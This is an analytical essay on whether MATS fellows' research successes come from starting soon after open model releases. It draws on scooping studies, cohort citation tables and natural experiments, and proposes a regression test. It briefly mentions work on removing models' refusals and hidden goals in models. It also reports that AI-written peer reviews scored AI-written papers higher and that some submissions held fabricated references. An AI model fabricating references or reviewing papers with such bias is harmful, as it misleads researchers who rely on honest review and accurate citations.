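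Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work on average. The loss was 16% for veterans but 34% for novices, which is the more relevant figure for fellows. A well-known laboratory that scooped a little-known one received 65% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46%. If AI safety works in the same way, a fellow who narrowly beats a famous company may still get less of the credit.

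There are good reasons to expect AI safety research to differ, though. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it mostly confirms the first, while two interpretability papers on the same question usually use different methods or models. The citation penalty also shrinks to 4% when Hill and Stein compare papers in the same journal, so journal placement accounts for most of it. No editor can reject a fellow's forum post or preprint for lack of novelty, although conference reviewers may object later.

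Structural biologists are also unusually secretive, and most rarely share results before publication. Fellows and their mentors talk more openly, so a fellow is more likely to hear of a rival halfway through a project and change course. Biologists scooped at that stage often broadened their papers, but they took 1.4 years longer to deposit their results than those scooped after depositing, and few fellows have that much time.

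#### Rushing

The fear of being scooped can also lower the quality of the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) starts from a model in which working longer on a project improves it but raises the risk of losing the race. In this model, important projects attract more competitors, so scientists rush them the most.

To test this, they predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists knew beforehand. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months faster, and the measured quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

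Because promising proteins might be harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups, which suggests that competition causes at least part of the link. In a survey experiment covering several fields, researchers who believed a project was competitive expected to work faster and do fewer checks.

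Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A typical structure costs about $120,000 to replicate.

Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI safety, where quality is much harder to score. Fellows face similar pressure even without a rival, because their programme ends on a fixed date and they often aim for a particular conference. In the 2024 extension, deadlines on 22 May and 29 May fell in the second of four months and shaped how fellows planned their work.

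Repeating an interpretability experiment costs far less than determining a protein structure again, so mistakes should be easier to fix, but the reward for fixing them may be small. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, a project from the Winter 2024 cohort, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits, including the one for the John and Mary task. They found that two of them, including the John and Mary circuit, could behave quite differently from the full model even on ordinary examples of the task. MATS lists two citations for the paper, and 449 for another from the same cohort about whether models recognise their own writing. Two papers are little evidence, but they are consistent with the worry that researchers get more credit for publishing first than for checking earlier work.

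### What AI agents do to the lag

AI agents can now write the code for an interpretability experiment, run it and draft the paper. By September 2025, Nanda thought his fellows were strikingly better than a year earlier, and he gave better language models a good part of the credit. He also reported that simple interpretability agents could find a goal hidden in a model.

Interpretability research suits AI agents because every experiment runs on a computer and gives quick feedback. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called it "a dream problem for research agents". In his view, the difficulty had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their output. His system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether repeating the experiment gives the same result, and whether the finding holds more widely.

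In the simple model above, agents reduce *m*, the time a group needs to do the work. That helps a lot when many people have already thought of the question. With 50 groups, cutting the work from a month to a week halves the expected lag, but with five groups it makes little difference, because most of the delay comes before anyone starts. Agents would not have led to the refusal finding much sooner if nobody had asked them to look for a single direction. But they might have helped the team abandon its circuit search earlier, or suggested the simpler question themselves.

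Agents also increase *n*, the number of groups able to answer. Someone who cannot program well can now attempt a project that used to require a trained fellow. Submissions to the 2026 workshop suggest that many people are trying. They grew two and a half times in seven months, and 24% had a single author, up from 9% in 2024. One person was first author of six papers. General growth in the field explains some of this, and the workshop's figures can't separate it from the effect of AI.

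The number of good papers has not grown in proportion to the total. The organisers rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because the abstract made no sense or the references included serious fabrications. They also ran the papers through a detector of AI-written text. More than 90% of the papers they chose as highlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted. The detector checks only the text, so researchers may have used agents for the experiments in the best papers and written the text themselves.

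Journals and preprint servers face the same problem. The preprint server arXiv temporarily bans authors who submit AI-written text without checking it. Single-author papers at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* increased 13-fold in one year, and the journal has begun to impose annual quotas. A researcher who submits only single-author papers may normally submit two a year, while one whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. These quotas hardly affect fellows, who rarely finish more than one or two papers in a programme, and they do not apply to forum posts, where many fellowship results first appear.

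Checking results may therefore come to take longer than running experiments. An agent can finish a steering experiment overnight, but a mentor with little time each week still has to decide whether to believe the result. Peer review helps less than it used to, since by 2026 the same detector flagged at least some text as AI-written in half of the workshop's reviews. The reviews it classed as AI-written also gave heavily AI-written papers higher scores than human reviews did.

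This probably shifts the advantage in fellowships from having time to write code to having someone experienced judge the result. A fellow with a good mentor can still be the first to publish an answer that other researchers trust, even if someone's AI agent posted a similar one a week earlier.

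## How much of the success timing can explain

Anyone could download Meta's Llama 2, Gemma Scope and the small versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the day each came out. A release can therefore explain why a result appeared in August 2023 and not in 2021, but not why one fellow found it when thousands of other people had the same files.

Timing can explain who got the answer only when combined with another condition that some people met and others didn't. The most likely one is being free to start immediately, as new fellows often were. That would help explain why a fellow got the answer rather than a busier researcher, but not why it was Rimsky rather than someone else in the Summer 2023 cohort.

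### The missing comparison group

Most of the cases so far are successes that people still cite. Learning whether an early start on a new model helped also requires looking at projects that started just as early and had little effect.

Suppose fellows ran 40 projects on a model within three months of its release and another 40 on older models, and four projects in each group became well known. The success rate was 10% in both groups, so starting early made no difference. But someone who remembered only the four early successes would notice that they came soon after the release and conclude that timing mattered.

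One Summer 2023 paper has 1,062 citations and another has six. Both teams had the same public models and software available that summer, so the cohort's timing does not explain the difference.

Nobody seems to have published a list of unsuccessful fellowship projects and the models they used. The nearest substitute, in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, is a table of publications and citations by cohort that at least includes fellows who published nothing.

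### What the figures for each cohort show

That analysis has no named author and is not on MATS's own website, so its origin needs checking before anyone relies on it. It seems to come from MATS, because it combines a tracker of alumni publications with applicants' coding test results, education and review scores, which few people outside MATS could have. A companion page, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, evaluates how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows and recommends changes for autumn. Both are probably internal working documents. The numbers are likely to be real, but they deserve less trust than those in a signed impact report.

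| Group | Likely programme | Fellows | With a tracked publication | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 | 26 | 14 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | Extension | 25 | 19 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 42 | 26 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | Extension | 33 | 31 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2025 | 27 | 19 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | Extension | 46 | 37 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 21 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | Extension | 75 | 47 | 8.3 |
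| 9.0 | January 2026 | 87 | 12 | 2.2 |

The dates in the second column are inferred by counting back from group 10.0, which ran in summer 2026. By that count, the summer 2023 group was 4.0, so the table leaves out the group that produced the Llama 2 steering posts and the sparse autoencoder paper. The table also counts repeat participants only in their latest group, which moves their earlier citations to a later row.

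#### Why the fall is not evidence of decline

Mean citations fall from more than 40 in the earliest groups to 8.3 in the 8.1 group. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so a decline would be expected whether or not easy questions were running out. MATS gives the same warning about publication rates, since the 9.0 fellows had had about six months to publish and the 6.0 fellows about two years.

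A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the count dates from July 2026 and that a typical paper appears six months after its cohort starts. Papers from 5.0 have then had about 24 months to collect citations, and papers from 7.0 about 12. If equally important papers gain citations at a steady rate, the expected mean for 7.0 is:

41.7 × (12 / 24) = 20.9

But citations often arrive faster as a paper becomes known and the field grows. If the monthly rate rises in proportion to a paper's age, the total grows with the square of its age:

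41.7 × (12 / 24)² = 10.4

The actual figure is 10.3, half of what the first assumption predicts and almost exactly what the second predicts. For the extension groups, the same calculation starts from 45.9. It gives between 11.5 and 23.0 for 7.1, whose actual mean is 18.9. For 8.1, with about six months of citations, it gives between 2.9 and 11.5, and the actual mean is 8.3. The figures therefore fit a decline, no change or an improvement, depending on how citations build up.

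#### How much depends on a few people

A mean is also a poor measure of a typical fellow's citations when a few papers receive most of them. If the means cover every fellow listed, groups 5.0 and 5.1 have about 2,230 citations between them. The refusal study, which came out of that winter's programme, has more than 400. It would account for about 18% of the total if counted once, and about 36% if counted for both MATS fellows on the paper.

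A member of the MATS team wrote in *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* that the top one to five fellows were plausibly responsible for most of the impact. They also expected fellows' later careers to matter more than their research during the programme, so citations may not measure most of what MATS is trying to achieve.

The table gives some idea of how large the missing comparison group is. Of the 199 fellows in groups 5.0 to 7.1 who had had at least a year to publish, 53 (27%) had no tracked publication. Some may have tried a new model early and found nothing worth writing up, while others may have taken a job or done work that doesn't lead to papers. The table can't separate these possibilities because it doesn't record which models the fellows used.

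MATS tested whether information from applications could predict which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, its statistical models ranked the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results are optimistic, because MATS tested the models on the same small groups it used to build them. The best single predictor in the two most recent cohorts was a score for the applicant's earlier publications. Part of the difference between fellows therefore existed before they arrived, regardless of which AI models or tools were released that season.

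### Cheap tools in other sciences

Economists have studied the effect of new research tools more rigorously. They look for a natural experiment, in which a tool suddenly becomes cheap or available for reasons that have nothing to do with the researchers. They then compare people or topics that the change affected with similar ones that it did not:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

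The subtraction removes anything that happened to both groups, such as general growth in publishing.

#### Kinect

In November 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a $150 motion-sensing accessory for its Xbox games console. A week later a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, published software that let other computers use it. Researchers had been paying $10,000 to $20,000 for three-dimensional cameras and writing their own code to interpret the images, but Kinect did much of the interpretation itself.

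Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, followed computer scientists and electrical engineers from four years before the release to four years after it. They matched each group of Kinect-era researchers to others with similar earlier publication records, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics. Among researchers who already worked on motion sensing, output rose by 9% relative to the matched group. Among those who entered the subject only after Kinect, it rose by 65%. The entrants went from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their comparison group slipped from 1.09 to 1.02:

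(1.68 − 1.07) − (1.02 − 1.09) = 0.68 extra papers a year

The 9% figure is easier to trust than the 65% figure. Furman and Teodoridis counted researchers as entrants only if they later published on motion sensing, which leaves out everyone who bought a Kinect, tried it and had nothing to publish. Researchers who publish in a new area were also likely to increase their output anyway. The entrants also published more on other subjects, which could mean that Kinect helped their research more widely or that they were unusually productive. Judging Llama 2 by the fellows who became known for using it has the same problem.

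*Jack of all trades and master of knowledge* (Nagle and Teodoridis, 2020), another Kinect study, looked more directly at who takes up a new tool. It compared researchers of similar ability whose earlier work covered a wider or narrower range of subjects. Teodoridis (2021) reports in *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* that those with more varied records were three times as likely to use the technology afterwards. She argues that a good tool replaces some specialist knowledge, so people with broad interests can try ideas in fields that were previously closed to them. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, she found that these generalists also brought in specialists from other fields as collaborators.

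If the same is true of fellowships, the people best placed to use a new model may be those who know several areas moderately well. That might explain why these fellows succeeded and others didn't. It could be tested by checking fellows' backgrounds, but nobody appears to have done so.

#### Engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and put strict conditions on academic use. Late in the decade it signed two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that let academics use the mice under a simple free licence and had the non-profit Jackson Laboratory supply them.

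*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied 2,171 kinds of mouse, each linked to the paper that first described it. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite that paper, so citations are a fair measure of how much research the mouse made possible. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the rest formed the comparison group. Most of the mice in the comparison group were made with a technique whose patent holder did not enforce its rights.

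After a two-year adjustment period, annual citations to the newly available mice rose by 30% relative to the others. Citations from senior authors citing a mouse for the first time rose by 38%. Citations from authors who had already cited it rose by 13%, too little to distinguish from chance. These figures come from a working paper. The published version (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) again found that easier access brought in new researchers and more varied research, and did not reduce the creation of new mice.

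The effect also grew over time, from 22% in the first three years after the adjustment period to 43% later. Researchers kept finding new uses for the mice for years. If easier access had mainly set off a race for a few obvious results, the effect would probably have peaked early and then declined.

#### Satellite images

Landsat is NASA's long-running programme of satellite images of the Earth. From 1985 a private company sold the images for $4,400 each and banned buyers from sharing them. In 1995 the US government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing.

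In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) divided the Earth's surface into squares about 115 miles across. Because of clouds and technical faults, some squares had many clear satellite images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper access to the images should have helped research on the well-covered squares more, so the team used about 24,000 papers to compare research on the two groups before and after 1995.

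The number of papers about a well-covered square increased roughly threefold relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers increased sixfold. The sixfold increase involves few papers, because there were initially only about two highly cited papers per thousand squares per year. But highly cited papers did increase, so the extra research was not just low-quality work by people who had been unwilling to pay.

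Many of the people who benefited had been short of money. Growth was faster among researchers at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Papers by teams new to Landsat covered 3,982 places that nobody had studied with it before, while teams with an experienced user added 1,965. Much of that difference arose because there were more newcomer papers, but a newcomer paper was still 15% more likely to cover a new place. The newcomer comparisons are descriptive, so they are weaker causal evidence than the comparison between squares.

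#### What carries over to fellowships

All three cases support the idea that cheap access leads to research that would not otherwise have happened, and that many of the people who do it are new to the area. This makes the first part of the timing explanation more believable, and it would be surprising if Llama 2 had been an exception.

However, the people these studies counted as new to an area were already experienced researchers. The Kinect entrants had each published at least three papers in the four years before the release. The new users of engineered mice were senior scientists, because Murray and colleagues looked at each paper's last author, who usually runs the laboratory. None of the studies measured what happens when someone with little research experience gets a new tool and an hour a week with an expert. A MATS fellow with a strong publication record resembles the people in these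 studies more than an undergraduate does.

The studies also measured how much research followed, while the claim about fellowships concerns who got a few important answers first. Papers about a place could triple even if famous laboratories made every important discovery there. Researchers can also use a mouse or a satellite image to study hundreds of separate questions, so growing use does not show whether the opportunity to answer any one of them passed quickly.

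Finally, each study had mice, places or researchers that the change affected less or not at all. Llama 2 became available to the whole field at once, so no group of AI safety researchers had to manage without it. The Landsat study suggests that a partial solution is to compare questions instead of people. If open weights mattered, experiments that need a chat model's activations should have increased more after July 2023 than experiments that need only its text. If both increased equally, the general growth of the field would be a better explanation than open weights.

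### Three other explanations

#### The mentor chose a good problem

Fellows may have succeeded because their mentors gave them unusually good questions. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 38% of fellows in the programme that produced the refusal study named mentorship as its most valuable element. Mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference. If so many could do good research, ability alone does little to explain why only a few became well known.

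MATS also filters the problems before fellows arrive. *MATS mentor selection* describes a process that consults experts with different views about which research directions are promising. Some mentors then pick fellows by their own methods. MATS reports that for summer 2026, 14 of Nanda's trainees failed the general screening but advanced anyway, and that mentors ranked 57% of them as candidates, mostly through Nanda's separate process.

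Nanda was surprised by the influence of the refusal study, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, because a mentor who could reliably pick successful projects should have expected it. Few alumni credit the programme with greatly improving their papers either. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, only 8% said that MATS had made the quality of their publication "much higher". However, this is a personal judgement, and alumni may underrate help they received early in a project, such as help choosing the question.

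If mentors are the main cause, a given mentor's fellows should do about equally well whether or not an important model has just come out. If timing is the main cause, they should do better in the cohorts that follow such a release.

#### The host laboratory had a wide reach

A paper also gets more attention when its authors work at a well-known company. The study of sycophancy in five assistants came mostly from Anthropic, whose staff and followers would have heard about it immediately. The research on scooping in biology found that well-known laboratories have a similar advantage.

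If reach helps papers succeed, then among papers that appeared equally soon after the same release, those with a co-author at a leading AI company should collect more citations. Timing alone gives no reason to expect this difference. It would still be hard to tell whether reach or quality caused it, because company researchers may also improve the work.

#### People remember the successes

The pattern might also come from which cases people choose to discuss. People don't write retrospectives about fellows who tried Llama 2 in its first week and found nothing. They can also choose which model release to count from. Someone could argue that the refusal finding quickly followed a new model by pointing to Llama 3, which came out the same month as the finding, and ignoring Llama 2, which came out nine months earlier.

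This flexibility grows as developers release more models. At the pace Raschka counted in early 2026, any paper would appear a couple of days after a notable open release, so almost every result, including unimportant ones, would come "soon after a new release."

In a complete list of projects, early papers should be cited more than late ones if timing explains the pattern, but not if selective memory does.

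### A test using MATS's own papers

Researchers could check these predictions against each other with public information, because MATS lists its papers along with their authors, fellows and dates. The work would have four steps:

1. Collect every paper by a MATS fellow, including those that MATS does not highlight, and find the date of its first public version. A forum post counts.
2. Record the newest model the experiment used and the earliest public model that would have been good enough, and calculate the months since each came out.
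3. Record whether the experiment needed weights, fine-tuning or only text, who the mentor was, what the subject was, and whether any co-author worked at a leading AI company.
4. Count the citations the paper received in its first 12 months, so that old and new papers have had the same time.

Two people should do the second step separately, without seeing the citations. Otherwise they may unconsciously decide that the famous papers depended on a recent release. Recording two models per paper prevents the trick with Llama 3.

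A trial with five entries shows why the dates should be interpreted carefully. For each paper, the table uses the date on MATS's list and a model named in the paper's summary there.

| Subject of the paper | Listed date | Model named | Model released | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | August 2023 | Llama 3 | April 2024 | −8 |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | 3 |
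| Protecting the refusal direction from removal | September 2026 | Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 29 |
| Containing unwanted behaviour learned in training | October 2026 | Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 18 |
| Rewarding misbehaviour in models trained for good character | November 2026 | gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 15 |

The number is negative because the list pairs the date of the activation addition paper's first version with the summary of a later version, by which time the team had added Llama 3 to its experiments. The dates can also be wrong, since by 22 November 2026 the list already included papers dated 7 and 8 December. Anyone running the test would have to open the first version of each paper.

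The project with the 29-month gap tries to stop people from using the refusal study's technique to remove a model's refusals, and compares its defence with existing ones. Researchers have good reason to use an older model for this, so a long gap does not always mean that a team was slow.

Some papers have no model to record, such as a study of whether outsiders can detect AI training from a data centre's power use. These papers are a useful comparison because model releases should have little effect on how often people cite them.

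#### Separating the explanations

With the data in hand, a researcher could fit this equation:

log(1 + citations in 12 months) = a + b × log(1 + months since release) + mentor + company co-author + subject + quarter

The last four terms adjust for mentor differences, company co-authors, popular subjects and the growth of the field. The number b shows how citations change with delay. Suppose b is −0.3 and two otherwise similar papers appear one month and seven months after a release. The difference between them is −0.3 × log(8 / 2), or about −0.42, so the later paper would receive roughly a third fewer citations.

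A value of b near zero would support the selective memory explanation. If b is clearly negative but shrinks almost to zero when the mentor term is added, mentors who picked good questions also happened to pick new models. A large company term would support the explanation based on reach. These explanations can all be partly true, and the equation would roughly show how much each contributes.

Papers about a new model may attract citations simply because many people are using that model. A researcher could test for this by comparing releases that opened new subjects, such as Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1, with a popular upgrade such as Llama 3. If timing matters because a release makes new questions easy to study, early papers should have a large advantage after Llama 2 and R1 and a small one after Llama 3. Popularity alone would produce similar advantages after all three.

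A sample of MATS papers can show whether early papers did better, but not whether fellows did better than other people. Testing that requires comparing each paper with two or three from outside the fellowships that used the same model and a similar method in the same quarter. If the outside papers appeared just as early and received as many citations, fellows had no advantage from timing.

#### Cost and statistical power

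Coding 215 papers twice for this test, at 20 minutes each time, would take about 143 hours, which a single SPAR project could cover. Finding the outside papers would take longer, but a second participant could do that.

The small number of papers is a bigger limitation. About 150 are old enough, or nearly so, for a 12-month citation count. Suppose half are early and half late, and the natural logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1.3, which is plausible for such uneven counts. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if early papers had about 1.8 times as many citations as late ones. It could detect a large timing effect or show that one is unlikely, but it would probably miss an advantage of 20% or 30%.

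Adding papers from SPAR and other fellowships would make the sample larger. Adding projects that never became papers would help more, because leaving them out could hide the failures that the comparison needs. MATS could identify these projects from its records and ask the former fellows which model they had planned to use, when they started and why they stopped.
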